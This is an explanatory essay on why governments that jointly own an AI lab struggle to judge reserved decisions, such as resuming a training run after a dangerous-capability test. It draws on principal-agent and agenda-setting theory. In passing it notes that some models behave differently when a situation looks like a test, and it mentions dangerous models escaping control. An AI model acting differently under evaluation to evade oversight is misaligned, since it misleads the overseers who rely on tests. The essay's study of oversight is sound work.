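# Expertise Asymmetry Between Member Governments and the Technical Staff of an AI Lab

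## Why governments struggle to judge the decisions they reserve

Expertise asymmetry is a gap in knowledge and skill between the people who have the right to decide a matter and the people who understand it. It occurs wherever a lay body oversees a technical one, such as a minister overseeing a health agency or trustees overseeing a hospital's surgeons. It is acute when several states jointly set up an AI laboratory and reserve the most dangerous decisions for themselves.

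A joint lab is an AI laboratory that several states own, fund or govern together. Its highest authority is a council made up of one delegate from each member government, typically a diplomat or senior ministry official. The lab's director and employees work under the council, doing the technical work and writing the papers on which it votes. The founding agreement leaves ordinary business to management but lists a few reserved decisions, which the lab may not take without the council's approval. These might include starting a very large training run (the weeks or months of computation in which a model learns from data), resuming one after a warning, or releasing a model to the public.

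Economists would call the council a principal, which delegates a task, and the lab its agent, which carries the task out and may want something different. Researchers who have spent a year on an experiment usually want to see how it ends. Their governments may want that too, but they will also have to answer for the result if it goes badly. By reserving a decision, the governments take back a small part of what they delegated, at the moment when a difference in aims could harm them most. They regain the right to decide, but the knowledge needed to judge the decision remains with the lab's staff.

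### A lab that seven states are setting up

Seven European countries are now setting up an arrangement of roughly this kind. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris on 2 December 2026, with the backing of the European Commission. In *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the French presidency (Élysée) describes it as an open, non-profit research lab for projects that are too long-term for venture capital and need too much computing power for universities.

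The Élysée puts the first phase's resources at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the German Schwarz group, have committed €800 million over five years. Part of that will come as computing time and engineering help, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, a French-language news report on the launch. The states plan to add 100 million hours a year for five years on GPUs, the processors used for most AI training. That is equivalent to running about 11,400 GPUs continuously.

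The legal structure matters more here than the money. According to Libnanews, the states are preparing a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), a legal form for joint digital projects under EU law. The consortium will pool their computing capacity and be the shareholder of the lab, a non-profit European company. The lab will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. The consortium will therefore own the lab, but nearly all knowledge of the work will arise inside the lab. An advisory committee of scientists and entrepreneurs, serving in a personal capacity, will help choose the management and the first research topics and set the rules for allocating public computing time. These are founding tasks, and Libnanews mentions no standing duty to explain the lab's work to its shareholder.

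At the launch, the states were still examining the computing offer and preparing the consortium and the lab's legal entity, the Polish newspaper Super Express reports in *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*. The founders have not said how the GPU hours will be divided among the seven states, which sites will supply them, or under what licences the lab will publish its results and models. They expect the lab to start operating in the second quarter of 2027.

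Libnanews also mentions no decision that the consortium will reserve for itself. The consortium may reserve none, because the founders may not think the planned research on models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools for science requires a vote of seven governments. But a shareholder can ordinarily replace a company's directors, and if something goes wrong, voters will ask their government about a lab it partly owns, regardless of which decisions the statutes reserve.

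### Nine governments and ten days

EFAI has no training run to vote on yet, so this example uses an invented lab with nine member governments. Its founding agreement requires the staff to test every large model at fixed points during training. One test consists of 100 tasks in which the model must break into a computer system without human help. The members have agreed that a model that completes 50 or more may not continue training. If a model completes fewer than 50 but still shows a marked ability, training stops and only the council can let it resume.

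In the latest test, the model completed 31. The staff report to the council that a dangerous capability has appeared but is below the agreed limit. Management asks for permission to resume the run, which stays stopped until the council votes. The council has ten days to decide.

The nine delegates receive a forty-page paper written by the staff. Two of the delegates have science degrees, neither in computing. They can all call their capitals for advice, but while some people there follow AI policy, very few have ever trained a model.

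### Missing facts and missing skill

What do these delegates lack? The usual answer is "information", and it runs together three problems that need different cures.

Suppose the staff had also run the same test two weeks earlier in training, when the model completed 12 tasks. The forty-page paper includes only the later result of 31. The earlier result is hidden information, meaning that the staff have it and the council doesn't. Its omission is serious because the model gained 19 tasks in two weeks, and another 19 would take it to 50. The staff could easily fix this by adding the earlier result to the paper, where every delegate would see the problem at once, with or without a science degree.

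Hidden action is what the staff do while the council isn't watching. To get those 31 solutions from the model, a team may have spent three weeks building tools for it and let it attempt each task fifty times, or one person may have spent an afternoon on it. A strong model tested with little effort can get the same score as a weak model tested diligently, so the council cannot infer the effort from the score. Economists call this moral hazard, and they usually recommend watching the agent or tying the agent's reward to results. An honestly kept log of the testers' hours would also help.

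Even if the staff are honest, diligent and entirely open, an expertise gap remains, because the council cannot interpret the facts even when it has them. The delegates might get the earlier score, the work log and the full record of all 100 attempts, which comes to several thousand pages. In 22 of the 69 failures, the model got past the defences and then stopped one step from the end. It may have lacked the skill for the last step, in which case the score of 31 stands. Or it may have failed because of something trivial, such as the format for submitting its answer, which anyone with a copy of the model could fix in a day. In that case the true figure is 53 and the model is over the limit. The delegates have the same pages as the staff but can't tell which explanation is right, and another thousand pages would not help.

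A rough test of whether a delegate lacks information or expertise is whether full access to the lab's files would enable them to decide. If they lack expertise, the files would only give them more to read in the nine days left.

The staff can explain to the delegates why the model stopped, and a good explanation narrows the expertise gap, but the delegates have no independent way to check it. They end up judging whether to trust the person explaining, who works for the management that wants to resume. The gap does harm mainly when the lab's aims differ from the council's, or when the staff are sincerely wrong and nobody outside the lab can tell.

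The expertise gap also makes the other two problems harder to solve. A right to demand documents is little help to a delegate who doesn't know that labs run intermediate tests and so never asks for the earlier score. An inspector who can't tell careful testing from careless testing can watch the testers without learning whether they are doing the job well.

### Weber's dilettante

The classic account of this position is about a century old. In *Bureaucracy*, a chapter of his *Economy and Society*, the German sociologist Max Weber wrote that the political master who faces a trained official is always "in the position of a dilettante facing the expert". He thought this was true whether the master was a people armed with the referendum, a parliament that can vote no confidence, an aristocratic council, an elected president or an absolute monarch. Some of these rulers have powers much greater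 than a vote on a training run.

Officials then work to enlarge the advantage their training gives them. By Weber's account, they keep their knowledge and intentions secret wherever they can. Sometimes they have a good reason, because diplomats and armies cannot do everything in public, but often they are just protecting their position. They fight a parliament's attempts to acquire expert knowledge by its own means, such as a right of investigation, and they prefer a parliament that is badly informed and therefore powerless. Because officials' superiority comes first from training, a parliament that overcame all this secrecy would be better informed but, by Weber's logic, still a dilettante.

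Weber's most vivid example is Frederick the Great, whose officials ignored his angry decrees to abolish serfdom in Prussia, treating them as the passing ideas of an amateur. This is a case of hidden action, in the terms above. Weber concluded from such cases that an absolute monarch can be weaker against his officials than a constitutional king. The king can check what his officials tell him against public criticism, while the absolute monarch depends on them for everything he knows. A joint lab has good reasons for secrecy, since it may hold dangerous methods and a model worth stealing. But the more it keeps secret, the more its council will have to rely on the lab itself for information about the lab, as Frederick relied on his officials.

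Most of the delegates are officials, who are used to being the experts at home, where the minister is the dilettante. Weber thought that only private businesses, each in its own field, knew more than the bureaucracy, because a firm's errors cause it losses and may put it out of business, while an official who gets the statistics wrong faces no such consequence. A joint lab is not quite a private firm, but its relation to the ministries is close to the one Weber described, because its staff work with their model every day while officials on a ministry's AI desk read about it.

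Weber also described how rulers, as government grew more technical, gathered standing bodies of experts to check one another. The responsible experts put their positions in writing, other members gave reasoned opinions, and the ruler approved or rejected the outcome. Weber observed that this cumbersome procedure disappeared once administration needed quick and unambiguous decisions. Any scheme that gives the nine governments their own experts, or hands the vote to a board of experts, faces the same pressure because it has to work within ten days.

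Weber argued from historical cases without measuring anything, and he left open whether the power of officials was growing. He also denied that being indispensable makes people powerful, since slaves were indispensable to many economies but didn't rule them. So the staff's superior knowledge gives them a large advantage, but doesn't guarantee that they will get their way. However, one check on officials that he relied on looks weaker in an AI lab. A monarch could replace an inconvenient official because others were always waiting for promotion, and few officials were rich enough to risk dismissal. People who can train large AI models are scarce and other employers want them, so replacing them may hurt the council more than it hurts them.

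### What frontier AI adds

The developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models of the day, understand their models less well than Weber's official understood his files. They choose a design, a training objective and a large body of data, then train the model rather than programming its abilities one by one. They have to test it afterwards to find out what it can do, and sometimes it can do things they did not expect.

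Researchers disagree about how far such surprises can be avoided. Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), collected tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well, so nobody could have predicted the improvement from the smaller models' results. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps result from how the tasks are scored. If only a wholly correct answer earns credit, steady progress looks like a leap. This explanation doesn't reassure the council in the nine-government case, because the agreed limit counts only completed break-ins and gives no credit for getting one step from the end. A model could improve smoothly and its count could still go from 12 to 31 to 60. The council would need expertise to know that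 its own limit can make steady progress look sudden.

Test results are also a poor guide to how a model will behave in real use. A model that fails a task with the testers' tools may succeed with better ones, and some models behave differently when a situation looks like a test.

Delegates are also under pressure to decide quickly. A government can take months to review a medicine before licensing it, but stopping a training run takes expensive processors off their main task while rival developers continue. Under the computing allowance planned for EFAI, a ten-day pause would affect about 2.7 million GPU hours, although a sensible lab would use some of them for other work. Management therefore has good reasons to want a quick decision, but this is hardest on the delegates, who need the most time to understand the question.

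The newest complication is that the staff increasingly rely on AI to do the research. Anthropic (September 2026), which develops the Claude models, reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" refers to work graded AL4 on Anthropic's own scale, with Claude in the lead and people supervising. The figure deserves some suspicion because Anthropic is reporting on itself and used its own models to make the ratings. It also covers only one company, and it measures the share of research work, not the share of the judgments that matter for safety. But even if the true figure were half as large, a council that consulted the researchers would be asking them, for a good part of their work, about research they had supervised rather than done.

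This opens an expertise gap inside the lab. A professor can understand a doctoral student's result without having run the experiment, and a skilled researcher can learn a lot from a well-chosen sample, but how much a supervisor learns depends on how much there is to sample and how much time they have. Suppose that in the nine-government lab an AI system ran the break-in test, sorted the 69 failures by cause and drafted the summary for the council's paper. Two researchers then went through fifteen of the failures by hand. A delegate asks why the model stopped one step short in those 22 cases. The researchers looked at four of them and think the model lacked the skill. For the other eighteen they are relying on the AI's summary, and they have the same ten days as the council.

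## Formal authority, real authority and the value of staff advice

A delegate can still vote against the technical staff's advice. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Like Weber, they trace the difference to what each side knows. A boss can always reverse a subordinate, but will hold back if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same thing.

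### Why an uninformed council approves

Aghion and Tirole imagine a principal and an agent who face several projects that look identical at first. At least one would be bad for the principal, and at least one would be bad for the agent. Each can work to find out which is which, and learns either everything or nothing. In the nine-government lab, the projects might be to resume the run as it was, to resume it with some of the training data removed, or to go back to an earlier version of the model and continue from there.

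If the council has found out what these options are worth, it picks the one it likes best, whatever the staff propose. If it hasn't, it won't choose an option itself, because it might pick the bad one, so it either approves the staff's proposal or does nothing. Suppose the best option is worth 100 to the council, doing nothing is worth zero, and the staff's favourite is worth 80 to the council on average, because their interests are close but not identical. The council rightly approves the proposal, even though it knows it may not be getting its first choice. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping.

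This makes a long record of unanimous approvals hard to interpret, because a council would produce one either if it had lost control of its lab or if its staff made good proposals.

Aghion and Tirole show that a principal investigates less before agreeing when a decision is more urgent, so a short deadline makes rubber-stamping more likely. Their examples are company directors and outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the report or thesis if they waited for it before getting involved. The nine delegates are in a similar position because they get involved when the forty-page paper arrives.

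Shared ownership often has the same effect. Each of the nine governments would pay in full for its own investigation but get perhaps a ninth of the benefit, so each has a reason to wait for another to investigate. Aghion and Tirole find the opposite result when a little investigation is easy and more is very hard, because nine small efforts can then add up to more than one government would have done alone. Reading the paper takes only a small effort, but hiring someone who has trained a large model takes much more.

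Aghion and Tirole also note an exception in a footnote. The council's authority is empty only if the staff's proposal is at least as good as doing nothing. If one of the options would do real harm, the council can refuse to approve anything until the staff prove that they aren't proposing that one. But the proof has to be hard information, meaning information the other side can verify without effort or expense. The record of the 69 failed break-ins is hard information for an engineer but not for a diplomat, who has to take someone's word for what it means. The expertise gap therefore weakens the only use an uninformed council can still make of its formal authority.

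### What closer supervision costs

Aghion and Tirole's best-known result is that the obvious remedy, for the council to learn more and overrule the staff more often, weakens the staff's incentive to find good options. The staff put effort into finding them because they expect to get their way, and the more often the council overrules them, the less they gain from that effort.

Suppose the staff, left alone, find out what the options are worth 90% of the time. The council gets 80 in those cases, or 72 on average across all cases. Now suppose the council hires enough experts to find out for itself 20% of the time, and overrules the staff whenever it does. The staff's work then matters in only 80% of cases, and if their effort falls in proportion, their success rate drops from 90% to 72%. The council gets 100 when it knows the answer itself, and 80 in the other cases where the staff succeed.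 Its average falls to about 66, before paying the experts. To get back to an average of 72, it would have to know the answer itself about 60% of the time.

These numbers are invented, and so is the proportional fall in effort. Aghion and Tirole prove only that effort falls as interference rises, and they say the net effect on the principal can be positive or negative.

The effect may also be small in an AI lab. The nine governments' founding agreement requires the staff to run the break-in test, so that test doesn't depend on their enthusiasm. Aghion and Tirole set aside cases in which both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing, such as embezzlement, and in those cases more checking does improve behaviour. Supervision could still discourage voluntary investigation, for instance into why 22 attempts stopped one step from the end. But staff who suspect that the answer would keep their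 run stopped have little reason to investigate anyway.

A related result is that staff may withhold information that would make it easier for the council to investigate, such as the earlier test score of 12. This matters more for ambitious councils than for those that simply go along with staff.

Aghion and Tirole find that the staff share what they know only if they would gain more from a well-informed council than from getting their own way. If the two sides' interests are far apart, the staff keep quiet. A lab might tell the council more if the council could not overrule it.

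### How much biased advice can carry

So far the staff have made a proposal that the council accepts or refuses. They could instead describe the situation and leave the choice to the council. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from an informed adviser who wants something slightly different from what the listener wants. Their result is easiest to follow when the question is about size, such as how large the next training run should be.

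The scale of a run is measured from 0, the smallest that could be right for the council, to 1, the largest. Every scale in this range is equally likely to be right. The staff know which one is, but the council knows only the odds. The staff have a bias of 0.1, meaning they always want a run that much larger than the right one. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the scale chosen and the scale it wanted. The staff lose nothing by talking, and the council can't check what they say.

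The staff can't credibly report the exact number, because if the council believed them, they would add 0.1 to it. The council would then subtract 0.1, so the staff would add 0.2, and so on. Crawford and Sobel proved that only coarse statements can be credible, so the staff in effect divide the line into ranges and say which range the right scale is in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found and fixed mistakes in the proof, and the theorem still holds.

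Suppose there are two ranges, meeting at a cut-off c. If the staff say "below c", the council's best choice is the middle of that range, c/2. If they say "above c", it is (1 + c)/2. When the right scale is exactly c, the staff must be indifferent between the two statements, or they would do better to move the cut-off. They want c + 0.1, so this has to lie halfway between the council's two choices:

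c + 0.1 = (1 + 2c)/4, which gives c = 0.3.

The council will therefore choose 0.15 or 0.65. If the right scale is 0.25, the staff want 0.35, which is closer to 0.15, so they truthfully say "below 0.3". If the right scale is 0.35, they want 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so they truthfully say "above 0.3". "Below 0.3" is the more precise statement because it goes against the staff's wishes, so the council can interpret it more literally.

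A third range won't fit, because the same indifference condition makes each range longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three ranges would need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and the line is only 1 long. At a bias of 0.25 or more, even two ranges won't fit, so at 0.3 the staff's advice carries no information, because they would say the same thing whatever the truth was.

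If the right scale is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of length L, choosing the middle gives an average loss (squared error) of L²/12. A council that decides alone chooses 0.5, so its average loss is 1/12, or 0.083. With advice, it faces a range of length 0.3 three times in ten and one of length 0.7 seven times in ten, so its average loss is 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12, or 0.031. Advice cuts the typical error (the square root of the average loss) from 0.29 to 0.18.

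That is the best case. In his survey *Signaling Games* (2007), Sobel points out that there is always another equilibrium in which the adviser's messages carry no information and the listener ignores them, even if both want exactly the same thing. If a council has stopped listening, its staff have no reason to give it useful advice.

### Handing the decision over

If the council instead lets the staff choose, they pick a run that is 0.1 too large every time. The loss is 0.1², or 0.010, about a third of the loss with advice. Delegation does better because it uses everything the staff know, most of which is lost when they only advise, and the error it adds is small and constant.

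Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that a principal does better to delegate than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the example, the loss from two-range advice is always 1/48, or about 0.021, greater than the loss from delegation, so delegation is better whenever advice conveys any information. Delegation is also better than deciding alone until the bias reaches about 0.29, the council's own typical error.

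Deciding alone costs 0.083 at every bias. The other arrangements compare as follows:

| Staff bias | Best advice | Loss with advice | Loss if staff choose freely | Loss if staff choose under the best ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below or above 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 (ceiling 0.9) |
| 0.2 | below or above 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 (ceiling 0.8) |
| 0.3 | none | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 (ceiling 0.7) |

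At a bias of 0.3, unrestricted delegation gives the council a loss of 0.090, and the council should decide alone. But deciding alone is only slightly better, and only because the staff can choose runs above 1, which are never right for the council. If the council forbids only those runs, the loss from delegation falls to 0.072, and delegation is again the better choice.

A lower ceiling of 0.7 does better still. The staff choose the ceiling whenever the right scale is above 0.4. Scales between 0.4 and 1 average 0.7, so the council would have chosen the same number if it knew only that the right scale was above 0.4. When the right scale is below 0.4, the council still benefits from the staff's knowledge.

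In a reserved decision, the staff propose and the council may refuse. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Staff who fear a refusal have a reason to propose whatever will pass, so the council loses some of the knowledge it wanted to use.

The vote on the stopped run is simpler than a choice of scale, since the council can only say yes or no. *Accept or Reject*, a paper on approving projects, reports that for decisions of this kind, advice and delegation lead to the same outcome when the adviser can influence an uninformed principal. Suppose the value of resuming is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to +1, and the staff want to resume whenever it is above −0.3. They recommend resuming in exactly those cases. When they do, the council infers that the value lies between −0.3 and 1, with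 an average of 0.35, and votes yes. On average, 3 out of 13 approvals are for runs the council would have refused to resume had it known the true value. The council can calculate this proportion in advance, but it can't tell which approvals are mistaken. The vote is a formality here, because the run resumes whenever the staff want it to, just as it would if the council had delegated the decision to them.

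### Expertise that one recommendation doesn't reveal

Delegation achieves the loss of 0.010 only if the council binds itself not to take the decision back. If the staff choose 0.74, a council that knows their bias can subtract 0.1, learn that the right scale is 0.64, and be tempted to overrule them. Staff who expect this will reveal less, and their advice will become vague again. A council with a reserved decision has kept the power to overrule the staff, so it can't get the full benefit of delegation.

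Callander (2008), in *A Theory of Policy Expertise*, argues that this problem comes partly from an oversimplified picture of expertise. Most formal theories treat expertise as a single piece of information. If the expert knows only one number, a single recommendation can reveal it and turn a layperson into an expert. Callander calls such expertise invertible. Real experts often know what would happen under many different options, and recommending one reveals little about the others.

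Suppose the lab's staff recommend resuming the run with one category of training data removed and tests twice a week. A delegate can't adjust this recommendation by subtracting a fixed amount, as they could with a single number. The recommendation also doesn't show what would happen if the lab removed two categories or tested daily. The council leaves the proposal alone because it doesn't know how to improve it, and the staff can rely on this without a promise from the council. Callander's theory therefore predicts that only sufficiently complex issues can be delegated.

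This is good for a legislature that wants to use its officials' knowledge, but less welcome for a council that reserved a decision because it was dangerous, since the council has delegated that decision without meaning to. Callander's argument also suggests that the council's control will be uneven, because it can correct for a known bias much more easily in a simple quantity, such as the size of a run, than in a technical judgment about why an AI model failed a test.

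### Where an AI lab departs from the theory

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the staff know the truth. The staff of an AI lab often don't, but this weakens the case for delegation less than one might expect, because the council knows even less. If the staff choose their best estimate plus 0.1, the council loses 0.010 plus the average squared error of the estimate. Delegation still beats deciding alone until the staff's typical error reaches about 0.27, and the council's own is 0.29, so the staff would have to know almost nothing for delegation to be worse. This assumes that the staff recognize how little they know. A team that is confidently wrong about those 22 near misses could do much worse.

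The staff's knowledge also depends on what they choose to look for. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, Pei (2015) studied an expert who must spend resources to get information before giving advice, and found that the expert reports all of it, because there is no point in acquiring information one would then withhold. A council may therefore hear everything its staff know and still miss what they avoided learning.

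Deimen and Szalay (2017) found a case in which advice beats delegation, reversing the usual ranking, because staff choose what information to collect. Staff who will make the decision themselves research what matters to them. If they have to persuade a council instead, they know it will discount advice based on such research, and in some problems this leads them to collect information that is equally useful to both sides. The gap between 0.031 and 0.010 may therefore not carry over to a lab where staff still have to decide which tests to run, as they do at any frontier lab.

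Hiring better staff isn't a sure remedy either. In a preliminary paper, *A Numerical Analysis of Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* (2011), Argenziano, Squintani and Severinov extended Crawford and Sobel's game to an imperfectly informed adviser and found that more accurate information doesn't always improve the outcome. *Advice and Competence* (2025) likewise describes tensions between an adviser's competence and the quality of advice a leader can expect.

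The theory also assumes that the council knows the size of the bias, which seems a stronger assumption for a new lab than for an old ministry. Suppose the council thinks the bias is 0.1 and it is really 0.3. If the council has delegated, it loses 0.090. If it has kept the decision and asked for advice, the staff will say "above 0.3" whenever the right scale is above 0.1, and the council, suspecting nothing, will go on choosing 0.15 or 0.65. It then loses 0.071, less than under delegation, because it never chooses anything larger than 0.65. Delegating with a ceiling of 0.7 reduces the loss further, to 0.054, and if the bias is 0.1 after all, the loss is only 0.015.

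The staff of a lab may also disagree among themselves. The testers may be more worried than the researchers whose run has stopped, but the council reads a single paper, which management has approved, so management's bias is the one that matters. Under some conditions, which matter for any scheme of opposing experts, several advisers with different biases can reveal more than a single adviser can. The governments on the council also differ in how cautious they are. If a majority of nine governments is enough, management has to satisfy only the fifth most cautious, but if the decision must be unanimous, it has to satisfy the most cautious.

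The assumption about losses is the hardest to defend. With squared errors, a run that is 0.1 too large is as bad as one that is 0.1 too small, and no mistake on the scale from 0 to 1 can produce a loss greater than 1. But a government can usually approve a larger run later, whereas it may be unable to undo the harm from a dangerous model that has been stolen or has escaped control.

Suppose the council counts an error on the large side 25 times as heavily as one on the small side, while the staff still want 0.1 too much. Delegation now gives an average loss of 0.25. If the council decides alone, it will choose about 0.17 and lose 0.23 on average, so it should no longer delegate freely even at this small bias. Advice doesn't help, because the council's caution has widened the gap between what the two sides want so much that the staff can't advise credibly. Delegation under a ceiling of 0.5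 is still better than deciding alone, with an average loss of 0.15.

The yes-or-no vote changes in a similar way. In the earlier example, the council followed its staff because the average approved run was worth having. Once the council counts harms more than about eleven times as heavily as gains, this no longer holds, and it should refuse. To change the council's mind, the staff would need evidence that it can check, because they would say the same things whenever they wanted to resume. Rubber-stamping is therefore rational only while the worst outcome is tolerable. Aghion and Tirole also mention very bad possible decisions as a reason not to hand over formal authority.

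If there is no limit to the possible harm, even these calculations stop being useful, because the average depends almost entirely on a rare disaster whose probability nobody can estimate well. The precise ranking of advice and delegation no longer holds, but two weaker conclusions still do: unverifiable advice loses value as interests diverge, and the council gains from leaving choices to the staff only within limits it has set beforehand.

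The nine governments' limit on completed break-ins depends on the staff, who count the break-ins and interpret the near misses. A limit on computing power would be a cruder guide to danger but much easier for a council to enforce. For example, the seven EFAI states plan to supply GPU hours, which they could meter without asking the lab.

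## How staff shape the options a political body sees

Even a council that understood a training run as well as its staff could end up with a decision it didn't want, because the staff also choose what it votes on. Agenda control is power over which options reach a vote, in what form and when. It is a separate advantage from superior knowledge, but in a joint lab the staff gain it because they know more. Nine diplomats can't draft a training plan, so they leave the drafting to management and vote on what management drafts.

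### Arranging the menu

The simplest method is to leave out an option. In the nine-government lab, going back to an earlier version of the model would throw away weeks of work. If the forty-page paper doesn't mention that option, few delegates will think to ask about it, and management can truthfully say it was keeping the paper short.

Flanking is harder to spot because the list of options looks complete. Suppose a paper offers three choices: abandon the run, resume it with less data and a weekly test, or resume it with no further tests. Almost everyone will pick the middle one and feel that they have made a choice. Offering several options doesn't prove flanking, though. Staff at the US Federal Reserve routinely write a set of alternatives for the committee that sets interest rates. One way to check for flanking is to ask whether anyone in the organization would defend the outer options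 on their merits.

Timing also influences these delegates. The paper can arrive on the eighth of the ten days, or management can ask for approval only after it has booked the processors for the next stage.

The staff also choose the measure of success. They can open the paper with the 31 completed break-ins, the 53 attempts that at least got past the defences, or the gain of 19 tasks in two weeks. All three figures are correct, but what the delegates think they are discussing will depend heavily on which one comes first.

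The last method depends on the default, which is what happens if the council approves nothing. The founding agreement usually sets the default, so the staff may have no say in it, but it can help them more than all the other methods combined.

### What happens if the council says no

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied votes in which one body alone may make a proposal, which voters can only accept or reject. They had in mind American school districts, where a superintendent proposes a budget and residents vote on it. In their model, the proposer, whom they call the setter, knows what the voters want, and the voters know exactly what they are voting on, so any advantage the setter has comes only from controlling the agenda.

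Suppose the nine governments are deciding how much more training to allow before the next stop, on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (the rest of the planned run). They all want 4, and the staff want 9. The governments dislike each step away from 4 equally in both directions, and they vote yes if the proposal is no worse for them than refusing.

Suppose the member governments want 4 units of further training and can only accept or refuse what the staff propose. If refusing means no more training, they end up 4 units from what they want. A proposal of 8 would leave them equally far away, so they will accept anything up to 8. The staff know this and propose 8. The governments get twice the training they wanted and are no better off than if they had refused. If refusing instead means 3 units of training, they are only 1 unit from what they want, so they won't accept more than 5.

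| If the council approves nothing | Highest proposal it would accept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No more training (0) | 8 | 8 |
| A short stretch of training (3) | 5 | 5 |
| Over half of the rest (6) | 6 | 6, since the staff won't propose less |
| Nearly all of the rest (9) | 9 | 9, for the same reason |
| Any of these, but the council may amend | n/a | 4 |

Neither the council's preferences nor the staff's change from row to row, but the result ranges from 4 to 9 depending on the fallback, which matters as much as the vote.

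Perhaps surprisingly, a harsh fallback gives the staff more power than a mild one. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on the new one. The two applied the same reasoning to "zero-base" budgeting, a reform then before the US Congress that would have made programmes justify their budgets from nothing every few years. They concluded that if nobody wants a programme to end, the threat of a zero budget strengthens the agency that writes the proposal.

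They suggested Oregon as a possible test. A school district's fallback budget there depended on what it had spent in 1916, raised by 6% a year. Their model predicts that, other things equal, districts that spent less in 1916 will spend more today. They were still preparing the test when they published.

Their bridge example also shows that voters can approve an amount they would all like to cut. All nine governments here want 4, and all nine vote for 8. If the governments wanted different amounts, the staff would still get 8 under a simple majority with a fallback of 0, as long as the middle government wanted 4. Under unanimity, a single government that wanted 2 would limit the staff to 4.

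### If the nine governments fail to agree

In the nine-government lab, the run stays stopped until the council votes. This fallback of 0 looks like the most cautious rule available. How much it helps the staff depends on how much the governments dislike a stop. They may hardly mind a ten-day stop, because the lab can resume from a saved copy of the model. They will mind a three-month stop a good deal, with rival developers ahead and parliaments asking what the processors are for. Delay favours whichever side can wait longer, and once the stop seems as bad to the governments as being five steps from what they want, the staff can get the full 9.

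The reverse rule, under which the run resumes automatically if ten days pass without a decision, would be worse for the council, because a quarrel among the delegates would be enough to restart the run without any proposal from the staff.

A middle course would permit a short stretch of training by default, which brings the result in the table down to 5. But at the rate this model has been improving, a stretch that nobody approved might take it over the limit. Romer and Rosenthal's argument suggests a safer way to get the same benefit. The setter's power depends on how the voters rate a refusal, not on how much of the disputed thing a refusal gives them. The governments can therefore make a stop easier to live with while still allowing no training, by lining up other work for the processors in advance and giving the testers time to find out what went wrong in the 22 near misses. If the council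 then sees a stop as only two steps from ideal, the staff can get no more than 6, and if it would be content to see the run end, they have no leverage.

A right to amend serves the council even better if someone can write the amendment, because the council then gets exactly what it wants. Callander's point about complex expertise applies here, because very few delegates could redraft a plan for the training data, though any of them could cross out 8 and write 4.

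Rosenthal (2012) wrote in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Among other things, it leaves out that staff don't know exactly how much the council will accept, so a team that fears losing the vote may ask for 6 when it could have had 8.

A more worrying omission is that staff can make another proposal after a vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals, adapting each to the result of the last vote. Although the voters think ahead and the setter can't commit to future proposals, she still gets her favourite outcome, whatever the original fallback was, as long as the voters' preferences meet a condition that Ali and colleagues call manipulability.

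On a single scale she couldn't do this, since a majority that wants 4 and already has 5 won't vote for 6. The condition does hold in settings such as dividing up benefits or choosing on several dimensions at once, and a training plan has many parts. One majority might accept more training in return for more tests, and a different one might later give up some of those tests for early access to the model. A unanimity rule would block such trades, because any government could veto a change that made it worse off, but the council would also end up with its fallback more often.

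### Obama and his generals

For about two months in autumn 2009, President Barack Obama reviewed American strategy in Afghanistan with his military and civilian advisers. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the war, wanted about 40,000 more troops. The Los Angeles Times' *Obama asks military for options* reported that the service chiefs largely supported him and that the rest of the national security team was divided.

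Obama came to think he wasn't getting a choice. According to Woodward's *Military thwarted president seeking choice in Afghanistan* (2010), he told aides that the military were "really cooking this thing in the direction they wanted". At the eighth review session, on 11 November, he confronted them, saying, "You have given me one option." The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited this passage as evidence that officers and the defence secretary had colluded to narrow the debate.

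The press, however, counted four options. The Los Angeles Times' *Obama, war council to review Afghanistan troop options* described a range from 40,000 additional troops to fewer than 10,000. Both counts may be fair. All four options kept some form of counterinsurgency, the approach McChrystal favoured, so they offered a president who doubted that approach only a choice of scale.

Critics also saw flanking in the troop request, which Porter, in *The back door is left open*, described as placing the number McChrystal wanted between a "low risk" option of 80,000 troops and a "high risk" option of 20,000. Common Dreams (2009), a progressive news site, gave the final range as 20,000 to 40,000 and reported that the secretaries of defence and state and the country's top military officer had already settled on about 30,000.

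The planners describe the episode differently. A paper from Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, says that McChrystal confined the troop calculations to a small, hand-picked team because he feared that leaks would look like an attempt to pressure the president. These planners "showed the math" behind the request. In a 2010 discussion at Small Wars Journal, a recurring defence was that the military had offered the only course it believed would work. Any expert adviser who thinks that only one plan will work can either present it alone and appear to be bullying the decision-makers, or add options that nobody should choose.

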